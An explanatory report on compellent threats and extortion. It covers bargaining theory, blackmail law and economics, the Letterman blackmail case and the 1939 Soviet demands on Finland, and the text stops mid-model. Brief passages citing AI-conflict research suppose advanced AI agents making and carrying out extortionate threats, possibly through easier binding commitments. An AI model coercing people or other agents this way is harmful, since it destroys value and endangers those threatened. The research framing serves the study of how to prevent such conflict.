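# Compellent threats and extortion: why they waste value and when they are carried out

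## What a compellent threat is and what is lost when it is carried out

In a compellent threat, one party, the threatener, demands that another, the target, do something or hand something over, and threatens harm if the target refuses. Kidnappers, blackmailers and governments all make such threats. Lawyers, economists and political scientists have long studied them, and artificial intelligence researchers have more recently begun to. Much of this work concerns what happens after the target refuses. Carrying out the threat hurts the target and usually the threatener too, so both would have done better to settle, yet threateners sometimes carry it out.

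Suppose someone owns the strip of land between a neighbour's kitchen window and a mountain. The owner demands $1,000 by Friday and threatens to build a fence high enough to hide the mountain if the neighbour doesn't pay. This threat is compellent because the neighbour has to do something to avoid the fence. A threat to build the fence if the neighbour ever parked across the drive would be deterrent, because it would aim to stop the neighbour from doing something they had not yet done. The neighbour could comply by carrying on as before.

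Thomas Schelling named compellence in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, and distinguished it from deterrence by who must move first. A driver who parks across a road has nothing left to do, and whoever comes along decides whether to collide. It is harder for a driver to get a parked car out of the way, because he must build up so much speed that only the other driver can still prevent the crash. A compellent threat also needs a deadline, since a target who can always comply tomorrow has little reason to comply today. The target also needs assurance that it will be left alone if it complies. The neighbour who pays on Friday wants to know that there will be no second demand in the spring, and Schelling remarks that ordinary blackmailers find this assurance troublesome to give.

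Compellent threats also differ from deterrent ones in that they can cause damage even when they work. Often the only way to commit to an action is to begin it, so the threatener may have to inflict harm *until* the target gives way, whereas a deterrent threat inflicts it only *if* the target misbehaves. In Schelling's example, a landlord who wants a tenant out turns off the water and electricity and waits.

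### Extortion and hard bargaining

Many demands with a penalty attached are ordinary business, such as an employee threatening to quit without a raise or a customer threatening to shop elsewhere. These differ from extortion in what the threatener would do if it could make no demand.

Extortion is a compellent threat of harm that the threatener would have no reason to inflict if it could not make demands. *Blackmail: An Economic Analysis of the Law*, by Ginsburg and Shechtman, gives the example of a landowner building a fence. Up to some height, say six feet, each extra foot gives the owner privacy worth more than the timber costs. An owner who would build to six feet anyway, and who asks the neighbour for money to stop at four, is charging for giving up something of value. Above six feet, the timber still costs money but adds no privacy. An owner who threatens to build to twelve feet is committing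 extortion, because the top six feet are useful to the owner only because the neighbour dreads them.

The same test can be stated by comparing outcomes with the default, in which nobody makes a threat. In extortion, the threatener's preferred outcome is the target's surrender. The target finds both surrender and execution of the threat worse than the default, so it would prefer a world in which the threatener could make no credible threats. Carrying out the threat leaves the threatener worse off than either the default or dropping the matter would. A customer who walks out of a shop fails this test, because the shopkeeper ends up no worse off than if the customer had never come in.

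Once a threat has been made, though, extortion and trade look alike. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay by the researcher Tobias Baumann, observes that both parties are better off if the target pays than if the threat is carried out, just as buyer and seller both gain from a sale. The distinction depends entirely on what counts as the default outcome, which people disagree about.

Some of the disagreement concerns motive. If the owner enjoys the neighbour's misery and would build to twelve feet for that reason alone, then by the test there is no extortion. Ginsburg and Shechtman set this case aside on practical grounds, because courts cannot easily discover an owner's motives and a truly spiteful owner would normally rather build than sell. Other disagreements concern which side is changing the existing situation. The political scientist Todd Sechser (2011), in *Militarized Compellent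 Threats, 1918–2001*, recounts a dispute over American warnings to China about Taiwan in the 1950s, which Washington saw as deterring an attack but Beijing saw as forcing China to accept an unnatural division of its country. For his own dataset, Sechser counts a threat as compellent only if it demands a material change in the existing situation, and he takes no position on who is in the right. Baumann adds a case from domestic law. A pure egoist would not stop to help a stranger in an emergency, so a penalty for failing to help is technically extortion, yet hardly anyone objects to it, since the average person is better off with such a rule. The test works well in clear cases, but in the others the label depends on the baseline chosen, so it is better to state the baseline.

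Legal writers define these terms differently. *Blackmail* (Berman, 2011) defines extortion as a conditional threat to do something impermissible, and blackmail as a wrongful conditional threat to do something permissible, such as telling a wife about her husband's affair. In this report, blackmail means a threat to reveal damaging information unless the target pays or complies. It is usually a case of extortion as defined earlier in this report, because the blackmailer gains nothing by publishing.

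### What execution destroys

When a threat is carried out, the largest loss is normally the harm to the target. The threatener's own losses make up the execution cost, which has three parts: the direct expense of doing the harm, the expected retaliation, and the expected legal punishment. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda on conflict between advanced AI systems, lists the same three and for that reason compares carrying out a threat to going to war.

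Punishment counts as a loss from carrying out a threat only if it is added to the punishment for making the threat. A threatener who faces five years in prison whether or not he carries out the threat has no legal reason to stop. *Threats and criminal deterrence in several dimensions* explains that lawmakers who want to discourage people from carrying out threats therefore need a gap between the two penalties. Because penalties have a ceiling, a wide gap may require lighter penalties for making threats. Carrying out a threat also affects the threatener's reputation, making his next threat more believable but frightening off people who might have traded with him. Baumann expects the net effect to be bad for the threatener in most cases but calls this far from clear.

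In an example from Tobias Baumann's *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, Alice and Bob each have $10,000 and care only about money, valuing every dollar equally. Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money and costs her $500 to press. She demands $1,000 from Bob, or she will press it. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann also gives Bob a button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and costs him $1,000 to press (his balance may go below zero).

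| Outcome | Alice | Bob | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threat, or a threat dropped | $10,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Bob pays | $11,000 | $9,000 | $20,000 |
| Alice executes | $9,500 | $0 | $9,500 |
| Alice executes and Bob retaliates | $7,500 | −$1,000 | $6,500 |

Carrying out the threat destroys $10,500, or $13,500 if Bob strikes back. If Bob pays instead, the $1,000 moves to Alice and no value is lost, though he may bitterly, and perhaps rightly, resent paying.

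Successful extortion still harms society as a whole. *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation* (Posner 1974) makes this point about theft. A radio stolen intact has only changed hands, but the chance to steal radios leads people to spend time and money on burglary, and then on locks. Ginsburg and Shechtman apply the same reasoning to a blackmailer who spends $200 on research to uncover a secret that the target will pay $300 to suppress. The $300 is a transfer, but the $200 is wasted on uncovering information that will be hidden again. An owner who puts up six useless feet of fence to show that the threat is serious, then takes them down once the neighbour pays, wastes the timber in the same way. Threats therefore waste value through preparation and defence even if every target pays, and carrying them out adds a separate and often much larger loss.

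### Why a refusal followed by execution is puzzling

Suppose Alice and Bob both know every figure in the table. Bob would be better off paying Alice any amount under $10,000 than having the threat carried out. Alice would be better off accepting any payment, and would even do better to give Bob $499 than to press the button. The settlements that both prefer to execution therefore lie between Alice paying Bob $500 and Bob paying Alice $10,000. The width of this range, $10,500, is exactly the amount that execution would destroy, so there is more room for a deal when a conflict would waste more.

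Fearon (1995) established this for states in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. Two parties must divide $100 but can instead fight, at a cost of $20 each, with an even chance of taking everything. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so both prefer any split that gives each side more than $30. In general, if one side would win with probability *p* and the sides would bear costs *a* and *b* (as shares of the prize), then both prefer any division that gives the first side between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b* to a fight. This holds if there is a true probability of victory, neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and the prize can be divided. Many earlier writers thought that a war was explained if each side expected to gain more than it would lose. Fearon objected that this doesn't explain what stopped the two sides from agreeing beforehand on something better for both.

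Carrying out an extortion threat is in one way more puzzling than fighting a war, because an army that fights may win the territory, while Alice gains nothing by pressing the button. Schelling argues in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that the influence of pain on somebody's behaviour is what matters, not the pain itself. After Bob's final refusal, Alice has no behaviour left to influence in this dispute. She can do nothing and keep $10,000, or press the button for the sake of consistency and be left with $9,500. If Bob can work this out, he will refuse, and if Alice can work out that he will, she has no reason to threaten him. Shavell and Spier (2002) show formally in *Threats Without Binding Commitment* that a threat cannot extract money when carrying it out is costly and nothing binds the threatener to do so. Now suppose that Alice has wired the button to fire automatically on Friday unless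 the money arrives. Bob knows this and pays, so again the $10,500 is not lost.

With full information, then, the threat either fails or succeeds, and the harm does not occur in either case. A threat is carried out only if the target refuses and the threatener afterwards still prefers to act or has left itself no choice. The target's refusal and the threatener's decision to act need separate explanations.

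### Fearon's three explanations, applied to extortion

Fearon found three reasons why rational parties might fail to reach a bargain that both would prefer to fighting. He thought two of them were more convincing than the third.

The parties may have private information and a reason to lie about it. If both sides in the $100 example feel certain of victory, each values a fight at $80 and no split can satisfy them both. Ignorance alone doesn't explain the fight, because the sides could tell each other what they know, but each can gain by exaggerating. In extortion, the private information is more often about how much each party minds the outcome than about who would win. Bob knows how badly a refusal would hurt him, but Alice can only guess, and if he would willingly pay $1,000, he has good reason to deny it. Alice has good reason to claim that pressing the button would do her no harm, or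 that she would enjoy it. Each may therefore disbelieve the other even when the other is telling the truth. A threatener who doesn't know the target's resolve, meaning how much harm it will bear rather than give in, may then demand too much, as the Soviet Union did of Finland in 1939.

The parties may also be unable to commit themselves to a deal. Fearon had in mind states that would have an incentive to break an agreement and no authority above them to enforce it. For the target of a threat, this is the problem of assurance, because the target can't be sure that the threatener will stop making demands. If Bob expects nine more demands like the present one, paying now means losing all $10,000 in the end, so he gains nothing by starting. Sechser cites the political scientist Barry Posen, who similarly argued that yielding to a compellent threat invites further predation in a way that yielding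 to a deterrent threat does not. This problem explains well why targets refuse, but it explains less well why threats are then carried out, because a threatener's inability to promise restraint gives it no motive to do harm. Threats may instead be carried out because the threatener was able to commit itself. If it has removed its own option to hold back, it will carry out the threat at a loss when the target refuses anyway. AI agents may find such commitments easier to make than people do.

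Finally, the stakes may be indivisible. Only one prince can sit on the Spanish throne, for example. Fearon doubted that this explains much, since parties can nearly always add money, link the dispute to another one, or take turns. He notes that Mafia families have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. Clifton presents a version of this objection taken from the political scientist Robert Powell. Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth *d* to each, and the first would win a war with probability *p*, at a cost *c* to each side. They could instead let a trusted simulator draw the winner, giving the first country the same probability *p*. On average the first country would then get *pd* rather than *pd* − *c*, and the second would also save *c*. But the loser of the draw gets nothing, so it would still prefer to fight whenever *pd* (for the first country) or (1 − *p*)*d* (for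 the second) exceeds *c*, and the scheme includes no way to hold it to the result. Powell (2006) therefore argues that indivisible stakes are a commitment problem rather than a separate explanation. The same argument seems to apply to a demand for a single act, such as the release of one prisoner.

Clifton applies this framework to AI. The agenda lists extortion by powerful agents, and the carrying out of their threats, as a potentially disastrous failure of cooperation, and proposes that research on bargaining before wars may show when such threats arise and how to avoid them. It sets indivisibility aside and treats commitment problems and private information as the most likely causes. It also gives reasons to expect change, since losses from failed bargaining may grow with the power of the parties, and software agents may differ from people in how well they can bind themselves, modify themselves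 or predict one another. Clifton cautions that AI systems, or the people running them, may follow a complicated mix of rules of thumb that no theory of rational bargaining describes. I would add only that, as noted above, a theory built for wars, in which fighting can win the prize, explains refusals more readily than it explains a threatener who does harm and gains nothing by it.

### When extortion looks worthwhile

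Fearon explains why bargaining fails. In *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, Baumann uses three ratios to assess when anyone would find extortion attractive in the first place.

- **Gain against loss for the threatener.** Alice stands to gain $1,000 if Bob pays and to lose $500 if she has to execute, a ratio of 2. Baumann expects extortion to work well only if it is above 1.
- **Cost of giving in against further cost of refusing.** Paying costs Bob $1,000, and execution would cost him $9,000 more than that, a ratio of about 0.11. It should be below 1. A demand for $9,000 would raise it to 9, and Bob might as well refuse.
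- **Harm to the target against cost to the threatener.** This is $10,000 against $500, or 20, and it should be above 1.

According to Baumann, a single unfavourable ratio is enough to make extortion infeasible. Bob's retaliation button is an example. If he is certain to use it, Alice has $2,500 to lose, so her ratio of gain to loss falls from 2 to 0.4, and the ratio of harms falls from 20 to 4.4. Baumann applies the same reasoning to the Cold War. Either superpower could have inflicted enormous harm on the other, but neither could sensibly have demanded money under threat of a nuclear strike, because of the harm it would have suffered in return.

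The thresholds are rules of thumb. If Alice is sure to press the button after a refusal, she gains on average by threatening when the chance that Bob gives in is better than one in three, or better than five in seven if Bob would retaliate. Considering only this one exchange, Bob does better to pay if he puts the chance of execution above 10 per cent. A gain-to-loss ratio of exactly 1 corresponds to even odds, but nothing makes even odds the natural dividing line. A threatener who is nearly certain of payment can profit from a threat that would be ruinous to execute, so "infeasible" is too strong a word for a low ratio.

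The ratio of harms is harder to justify. In the lecture notes *Credible Commitments*, the political scientist Branislav Slantchev rejects the common argument that a credible threat must hurt the target more than the party executing it. The ratio is also harder to measure, because it compares Alice's loss with Bob's, whereas the other two each compare gains and losses for a single person. Unless both losses are in dollars, as in the example, there may be no common unit for them. Baumann leaves open how credibility fits into the scheme. This is an important gap, because all three ratios favour Alice in the original example, yet pressing the button would still leave her $500 poorer.

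## Blackmail without a binding commitment, and why the law forbids it

A blackmailer whose target has refused is in much the same position as Alice after Bob's refusal. Whether the target should take the threat seriously depends on what the blackmailer would gain from publishing anyway, such as a fee from a newspaper or the pleasure of revenge. A New York case from 2009 shows how hard that gain can be to judge.

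### The attempt to blackmail David Letterman

Robert "Joe" Halderman was a producer on *48 Hours*, a true-crime programme on CBS, the American network that also broadcast David Letterman's late-night talk show. According to the district attorney's announcement, reprinted by ENEWSPF, Halderman waited outside Letterman's Manhattan home at six in the morning on 9 September to deliver a letter. He wrote that he needed to "make a large chunk of money" by selling Letterman a "screenplay treatment". It was about Letterman's sexual relationships with women on his staff, and the price was $2 million. If Letterman didn't pay, a book and a screenplay about his private life would follow (Collins, 2009, *Blackmail suspect vowed David Letterman’s world was ‘about to collapse’*).

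As a television producer, Halderman could probably have found a buyer for a scandalous story about a celebrity, though hardly at $2 million, or he would have had little reason to approach Letterman. He may also have wanted revenge, since his lawyer later told the court that he had suffered from jealousy as well as money troubles (RNZ, *Prison sentence for Letterman blackmailer*, 2010). But he worked for the same network as Letterman and stood to lose his job. He had also learned of the affair by reading his then girlfriend's diary (The Washington Times, 2010), so a book would have exposed her too. Letterman could not have known whether publication would leave Halderman better or worse off.

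Letterman went to the authorities, and his side secretly recorded a later meeting with Halderman. Halderman said there that he had no plans except to sell Letterman the screenplay, a remark his own lawyer later quoted to the court (Newsday, 2009). He may have meant to assure Letterman that nobody else would see it. Taken literally, though, the remark suggests that he had no other use for the material and so had little to gain by carrying out the threat. By then, publication would also have given prosecutors more evidence, although Halderman didn't know that. Letterman's lawyer gave him a fake cheque for $2 million, and he was arrested on 1 October after trying to cash it (Los Angeles Times, 2009).

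The same night, Letterman told his audience about the plot and admitted the affairs, before prosecutors had unveiled the case, as the San Mateo Daily Journal noted. This removed most of what Halderman could still have gained, because a book would have contained less news and Letterman had little reason left to pay to stop it. But Letterman did this by inflicting part of the threatened harm on himself. His career suffered little, and Newsday observed that his ratings were stronger afterwards, though ratings are a poor measure of the harm the disclosure did at home.

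In March 2010 Halderman pleaded guilty to attempted grand larceny, which could have brought him 15 years in prison. A judge sentenced him to six months in jail, probation and 1,000 hours of community service, and he served four months, 6abc reported. UPI (2010) reported that the plea agreement barred him from publishing the private information. Publishing it would then have had legal consequences, which gave Letterman an assurance of silence that he could not have bought from Halderman directly.

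### What a threat can extract when nobody is bound

If Letterman had paid with a real cheque, Halderman could have come back for more or published anyway. Shavell and Spier's model centres on this problem. The threatener can't bind himself to publish if the target refuses or to keep quiet if the target pays, and he can publish only once. The University of Helsinki lecture slides *Schelling on bargaining* (2005) work through a model of the same form. In each period, the target chooses how much to pay. The threatener takes the money, then either publishes, which ends the game, or waits for the next period.

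Suppose the target loses 100 if the threatener publishes. Backward induction solves the game by starting with what a rational threatener would do in the last period and moving back one period at a time, assuming both parties foresee everything that comes later.

First, suppose that publication would leave the threatener 5 worse off, which puts him in Alice's position. He won't publish in the last period, so the target pays nothing then and, by the same reasoning, nothing in any earlier period. Adding more periods, even infinitely many, doesn't help him, because he can always avoid the loss by doing nothing.

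Now suppose that a newspaper would pay the threatener 20 for the story, and that the game lasts ten periods. In the tenth, he would sell the story even if the target had paid him, so the target doesn't pay. In the ninth, he can sell the story at once for 20 or wait and sell it in the tenth. If money that arrives one period later is worth nine tenths as much to him (a discount factor of 0.9), waiting is worth 18, so he sells at once and the target again pays nothing. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period, so the target refuses to pay in the first period and the threatener publishes immediately.

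The result is wasteful, since both would have preferred silence in return for any sum between 20 and 100. The threat is also carried out without uncertainty or a binding commitment on either side, which cannot happen in extortion proper. Here the threatener wants to publish anyway and has no way to sell a credible promise not to. This is Fearon's commitment problem, and it leads both to the victim's refusal to pay and to publication.

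If there is no last period, a stream of payments can buy silence. The target pays *p* every period. After receiving today's payment, the threatener can publish and gain 20, or wait for later payments worth 0.9*p* + 0.81*p* + 0.729*p* and so on, which total 9*p*. He keeps quiet if 9*p* is at least 20, so *p* must be at least about 2.2. Paying forever, starting now, costs the target 10*p*, and refusing costs 100, so the target will pay at most 10 a period. Any payment from about 2.2 to 10 a period can therefore buy silence.

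With a discount factor *δ*, a gain *b* to the threatener and a loss *v* to the target, each payment can range from (1 − *δ*)*b*/*δ* to (1 − *δ*)*v*. The Helsinki slides put the lower limit at (1 − *δ*)*b*, which is 2 here. That figure counts the current payment, but the threatener decides whether to publish after receiving it. After a payment of 2, he would compare 20 from the newspaper with future payments worth 18, and would publish. The range exists whenever *δ* is at least *b*/*v*, in this case 0.2, so some payment could keep even a rather impatient threatener quiet.

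Only the payments he still expects keep the blackmailer quiet. If the target pays 50 once and nothing afterwards, the blackmailer can still collect another 20 from the newspaper. On these assumptions, Letterman's $2 million would have been wasted whichever kind of blackmailer he faced. If Halderman stood to gain from publication, a single cheque wouldn't have stopped him, and if he stood to lose, Letterman didn't need to pay. Leppämäki (2025), in *Money Or Reputation*, also assumes that the blackmailer can't promise not to return, and finds that he earns a premium for keeping the secret after he is paid. There is a similar premium in the example above, where even the smallest workable stream of payments is worth 22.2 to the blackmailer when it begins, although the newspaper offers only 20.

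Endless payments are one equilibrium, and immediate publication is another (each party's conduct is the best reply to the other's). If the threatener expects nothing more from the target, he publishes at once, and if the target expects him to publish regardless, it pays nothing. In the model, the target can buy silence, but the model does not predict whether it will, or at what price within the range.

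It also assumes that the target knows what publication is worth to the threatener, which Letterman did not know. Suppose the target sees an even chance that publishing would bring the threatener 20 and an even chance that it would cost him something. The target then expects to lose 50 by refusing, so he will pay up to 5 a period, and payments from 2.2 to 5 can keep both kinds of threatener quiet. A threatener who would never publish collects the same money as one who would, because the target can't tell them apart until he refuses and sees whether the threatener publishes or gives up. If the target puts the chance of a real gain below about 22 per cent, any payment large enough to silence a threatener who would publish is more than the target is willing to pay.

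### A crime with lawful ingredients

Halderman's lawyer argued that his client had merely offered to sell a screenplay. He compared the $2 million with the seven-figure sums that Tiger Woods had reportedly paid women during his own scandal, as described in the ABA Journal's *Unswayed By 'Tiger Woods' Defense, Judge OKs Charges in Letterman Extortion Case*. The judge refused to dismiss the charge but wrote, as quoted by The Independent, that whether this was blackmail or business was "best left for a trial jury to decide".

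The argument drew on an old puzzle about why blackmail is a crime when people may generally tell true stories about one another and may ask for money. Ginsburg and Shechtman imagine a man with a photograph of a temperance campaigner drinking whiskey. He may send it to a newspaper or leave it in a drawer, but he commits a crime if he threatens to publish it unless the campaigner pays for it. Cook (2013), advising lawyers on how far a demand letter can go, quotes a Californian judgment that calls extortion a "paradoxical crime" for this reason.

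The paradox entered English law in 1827. From 1757 until then, blackmail meant threatening someone with death, arson or accusation of an infamous crime in order to get money. Killing and arson were already crimes. It was also unlawful to accuse someone without reasonable grounds, or to conceal a felony that one believed had taken place. A person selling silence was therefore either threatening to break the law or offering to break it. In 1827 Parliament made it an offence to demand money with menaces and "without any reasonable or probable cause", so a threat could now be criminal even if the threatened act was not.

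Judges struggled to apply the new wording. Britain's Motor Trade Association fixed car prices and kept a "stop list" of dealers whom its members would not supply, which the courts had held to be lawful. In 1926 one of its officials, Percy Denyer, offered a garage that had undercut the price a choice between paying £250 and going on the list. The owner took the letter to the police, and a jury convicted Denyer of blackmail. In a related case soon afterwards, Lord Justice Scrutton said that he could not understand the decision. He asked how it could be wrong for a landowner to accept £1,000 for leaving his land empty when he could lawfully build a house there that spoiled a neighbour's view. In 1937 the House of Lords ruled that a business could offer to accept money in place of a lawful but harmful act if it was pursuing some legitimate purpose beyond the money. An ordinary blackmailer, who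 threatens to reveal something he may lawfully reveal, was still guilty.

Ginsburg and Shechtman complain that this left the boundary obscure. They prefer the catch-all clause of the American Model Penal Code, a template for state criminal laws, which covers threats to inflict any harm "which would not benefit the actor". That is close to the line between the first two cases in Shavell and Spier's model. A blackmailer who would lose by publishing falls on the criminal side of it, and one with a newspaper waiting does not, unless another clause catches him. (The Code has a separate clause on exposing secrets, which would.)

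### Whether the ban makes economic sense

Ginsburg and Shechtman defend the ban mainly on the ground that it is wasteful to spend money uncovering a secret and then accept money to keep it hidden. They refine the point with the example of a reporter who spends $180 researching someone's private life because a newspaper has offered him $200 for the story. If he then decides that it would be wrong to publish, they would let him ask that person for up to $200, since he would have done the same research even if he couldn't sell his silence. If he could ask for $300, people would start researching secrets that no newspaper wanted.

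The efficient ceiling on the price of silence is therefore what the threatener would gain by publishing, which was 20 in the earlier example. But in that example, payments worth only 20 in total would not keep him quiet, so a lawful sale at the ceiling would need a court willing to enforce his promise.

Halderman got the secret from a diary in his girlfriend's possession, without paying for research. The legal scholar James Lindgren had raised this kind of case against the argument from waste. The economist Ronald Coase, who had made a similar argument, replied that the blackmailing transaction uses up resources even if the discovery was free. Lindgren answered that every bargain does that, and that damaging stories spread through gossip anyway. In a 1993 postscript, Ginsburg and Shechtman argue instead from what happens after the target refuses. Publishing takes some effort and gets the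 blackmailer nothing from this target, so he would do it only to make his next threat more believable, which they regard as an investment in a wasteful trade. This is a better reason to punish a professional blackmailer with further targets in mind than someone who stumbles on a single secret and has no plans for another.

Shavell (1993), in *An Economic Analysis of Threats and Their Illegality*, gives a reason to forbid blackmail that doesn't depend on how the blackmailer learned the secret. Punishing blackmail lets people do lawful but embarrassing things without fearing that they will have to pay to keep them private. This seems the better argument for a case like Letterman's. The fear harms even people who are never blackmailed, and it doesn't shrink when secrets are easy to find.

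The economists Walter Block and Robert McGee reject this approach in *Blackmail and "Economic" Analysis* (1998). They hold that whatever a person may lawfully do, he may lawfully threaten to do, and may accept money for not doing, and that only threats of violence against people or property should be crimes. They question why the law should aim to maximise wealth, and argue that even if it should, the case for banning blackmail fails. Some secrets take no resources to find, and since it would be expensive for courts to establish which ones do, concern about waste should favour legalising all blackmail. They also object to the idea that blackmail produces nothing. Bankrupt businesses waste resources too, and nobody proposes to jail their owners. People seek out information for its own sake, and what looks worthless to a planner may be valuable to somebody else.

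The comparison with bankruptcy is not very persuasive. A failed shop was trying to supply something that customers would want whether or not the shop existed, while a blackmailer's customer wants only protection from the blackmailer. Block and McGee are more persuasive when they describe blackmail as a voluntary exchange that leaves both sides better off, but this depends on what would have happened without it. The campaigner gains from the chance to buy the photograph if it was going to the newspaper anyway, but if the man with the camera would otherwise have kept it to himself, the campaigner would rather he had never been able to ask for money.

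Some defend legal blackmail on the grounds that it would discourage bad behaviour. Mises Wire, a libertarian outlet, suggests that a legal blackmail industry could make people pay for conduct that is wrong but not criminal. Ginsburg and Shechtman had answered an earlier form of this argument, from the legal scholar Richard Posner, with the example of a bookmaker who threatens to tell a gambler's elderly, pious parents about his betting. They argue that the news would make the parents unhappy, while the betting did them no harm as long as they didn't know about it, so frightening the son out of gambling can't simply be counted as a gain. Block and McGee reply that this is inconsistent, because Ginsburg and Shechtman are sure that a blackmailer's efforts have no value, yet become cautious about judging value when blackmail might do some good. This objection has some force, but it doesn't affect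 Shavell's argument, which rests on the fears of people with secrets.

Oddly, the law also lets a target offer money for silence, even though the result is the same as if the other party had asked for it. Yerokhin, in *The Social Cost of Blackmail* (2011), explains this with a model of bargaining. When the target is the only buyer and makes the offer, the offer tends to be too low for an efficient outcome, so punishing it would be counterproductive. He concludes that, under reasonable assumptions, efficiency can justify the ban on blackmail itself. In practice, the freedom to make the first offer helps few targets, because they often don't learn that someone has their secret until the demand arrives.

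### What changes when the demand is a crime

Suppose a successful demand would bring the threatener 60 in total, and a conviction would be as bad for him as losing 100. If the target reports him with probability *r*, and a report always leads to conviction and ends his chance to publish, the demand is worth 60(1 − *r*) − 100*r* on average. A threatener with no market for the secret will make the demand only if *r* is below 37.5 per cent. One who could quietly sell the story for 20 will make the demand only if *r* is below 25 per cent. Above that, he does better to sell the story without approaching the target. Prohibition therefore protects people whose secrets nobody else would buy, but it can lead to the immediate exposure of people whose secrets have a market and who might have preferred to pay.

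The ban also gives the target a counter-threat. A target who has refused to pay may not have gone to the police for fear that the secret will come out. Once the threatener publishes it, the target no longer has that reason to avoid reporting him. With an even chance of conviction, a threatener who would have gained 20 from publication now expects to lose 30. Any chance of conviction above one in five makes publication a net loss, which puts him in the position of the threatener in the first version of Shavell and Spier's model, who can extract nothing. The counter-threat is also more credible than the original threat, because after publication the target has little left to hide and may well want revenge.

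The penalty deters publication only while the target is holding back from going to the police. If the target will go to the police whatever happens, only a heavier penalty for publishing than for demanding could restrain the threatener. The penalty also works badly against an anonymous threatener. If the chance of conviction after publication is one in ten, the expected penalty offsets only half of his gain of 20, and the target may again pay.

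Reporting at once also carries a risk, because the secret may come out in court. If the chance of that is even, the target loses 50 on average by reporting, and would lose less by meeting any demand below 5 a period. A study of extortion in Latin America from Florida International University's Gordon Institute calls extortion a potential "perfect crime" because people hardly ever report it, though much of the extortion it covers involves threats other than exposure. Letterman had to testify before a grand jury, and Halderman's lawyer said he would have called Letterman to the stand if the case had gone to trial. Going to the police also meant that Letterman could no longer deter Halderman by threatening to report him. Once Halderman faced charges, he had less to lose by telling the story, but Letterman had already told it himself by the evening of the arrest.

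## The Soviet demands on Finland in 1939: threats under uncertainty

Unlike Alice with her button, a government that goes to war after a refusal may win what it demanded, so the main puzzle is why the two sides didn't settle first. In the autumn of 1939, the Soviet Union and Finland bargained for a month over a naval base, some islands and a strip of border land, and then went to war. Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* opens with this crisis and then models how a threatener that reasons correctly may still end up at war because it doesn't know how much the target is willing to bear.

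### The talks in Moscow and the war

In August 1939 the Soviet Union and Germany signed a pact with a secret protocol that placed Finland in the Soviet sphere. Moscow then made Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania accept Soviet military bases, and on 12 October it opened talks with Finland. It had already asked for military access to Finnish territory several times since 1938, as the historian Earl Ziemke notes. Stalin said he was concerned that an enemy might one day attack Leningrad through Finland, with or without Finnish consent. The city had 3.5 million people and was only 32 km from the Finnish border, within range of heavy artillery.

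In a memorandum of 14 October 1939, the Soviet government asked Finland for a 30-year lease on the port of Hanko, at the mouth of the Gulf of Finland, and the right to keep up to 5,000 men there. It also asked for islands in the Gulf, the western end of a peninsula on the Arctic coast, and part of the Karelian Isthmus, the neck of land that leads from Leningrad into Finland. Stalin offered 5,529 square kilometres, mostly forest of no military value, in exchange for these areas, which totalled 2,761 square kilometres.

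In *The Development of Finnish-Soviet Relations During the Autumn of 1939* (1940), the Ministry for Foreign Affairs of Finland published the notes the two governments exchanged. The ministry was arguing Finland's case, but the notes show that both governments softened their positions.

| | Soviet demands | Finnish offers |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-October | Hanko for 30 years, with 5,000 men; the Gulf islands; a broad strip of the Isthmus; no fortifications on either side of the border there | Some of the Gulf islands and a small bend in the Isthmus border; no base |
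| Late October | 4,000 men at Hanko, until the end of the war in Europe; a smaller strip | A larger strip, part of the Arctic peninsula and an agreement about the island of Suursaari; no base |
| November | Hanko or some islands near it, by lease, sale or exchange; a slightly smaller strip again; fortifications may stay | The southern part of Suursaari as well; no base |

Finland had kept the talks confidential, partly because it feared that publicity would make them a matter of Soviet prestige. On 31 October the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, announced the demands in a speech to the Supreme Soviet. He called them minimal and said that blocking an agreement would seriously harm Finland. Three days later, after another fruitless meeting, he told the Finnish delegates that it now seemed to be "up to the soldiers", according to Quillette's *Stopped Cold* (2021).

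On 9 November the Finns again refused any foreign base on their territory. Molotov replied by letter the same day that the objection was unfounded, because if Finland sold or exchanged Hanko, the base would no longer be on Finnish territory. He also sent the Finnish note back. Stalin seems to have been surprised at how little the Finns were offering, and asked whether they weren't even offering Ino, a fort on the Isthmus. One of the delegates, J. K. Paasikivi, had wanted to offer it, but the government in Helsinki had refused.

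The Finns went home on 13 November expecting the talks to resume. On 26 November Moscow claimed that Finnish guns had shelled Soviet troops at the border village of Mainila, and demanded that Finland pull its forces back 20 to 25 km. Finland denied the shelling and proposed a joint inquiry. Finnish and Russian historians have since concluded that the Soviet side fired the shells. On 29 November Finland offered neutral arbitration and a withdrawal of its troops from the Isthmus, but Moscow broke off relations before the Finnish envoy could deliver the note. The Red Army attacked the next day with about 450,000 men.

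Soviet commanders expected to win within weeks, and Moscow set up a puppet government of Finnish communists and declared that it recognised no other. This left the real government unable to negotiate or even surrender. But the Finns held out for more than two months. In late January 1940 Moscow dropped the puppet government and agreed to negotiate, and in February a better-prepared offensive broke through on the Isthmus. Under the peace treaty of 12 March, Finland gave up about 9 per cent of its territory, including the whole Isthmus, and granted the 30-year lease of Hanko that it had refused before the war.

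About 26,000 Finns were dead or missing. Sechser puts the Soviet dead at perhaps 127,000, and other estimates of the dead and missing are as high as 168,000. The League of Nations had expelled the Soviet Union, and the Red Army's performance encouraged Hitler to believe he could defeat it.

Finland did worse by fighting than it would have done by accepting the last Soviet proposal, provided that Stalin would have stopped there. It lost more land than he had asked for, as well as the lives of those killed in the war. Whether the Soviet Union also did worse is less clear, because it gained more by fighting than it had demanded. Yet if the two governments had signed the treaty of March 1940 in November 1939, they would have had the same border without the war. Finland would never have signed it then, and Stalin had not asked for so much. Neither side knew how the war would go, but a treaty with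 terms between those of November and March would probably have been better for both than fighting.

### A demand against a target of unknown resolve

In Sechser's model, the threatener demands a share of a prize worth 1 that the target owns. If the target refuses, the two fight a costly war for the whole prize, as in Fearon's example, and the threatener wins with probability *p*. War costs the target *c*<sub>T</sub>, so the target can expect 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>T</sub> from fighting. A threatener who knows these numbers therefore demands *p* + *c*<sub>T</sub>, the top of Fearon's range, and gets it.

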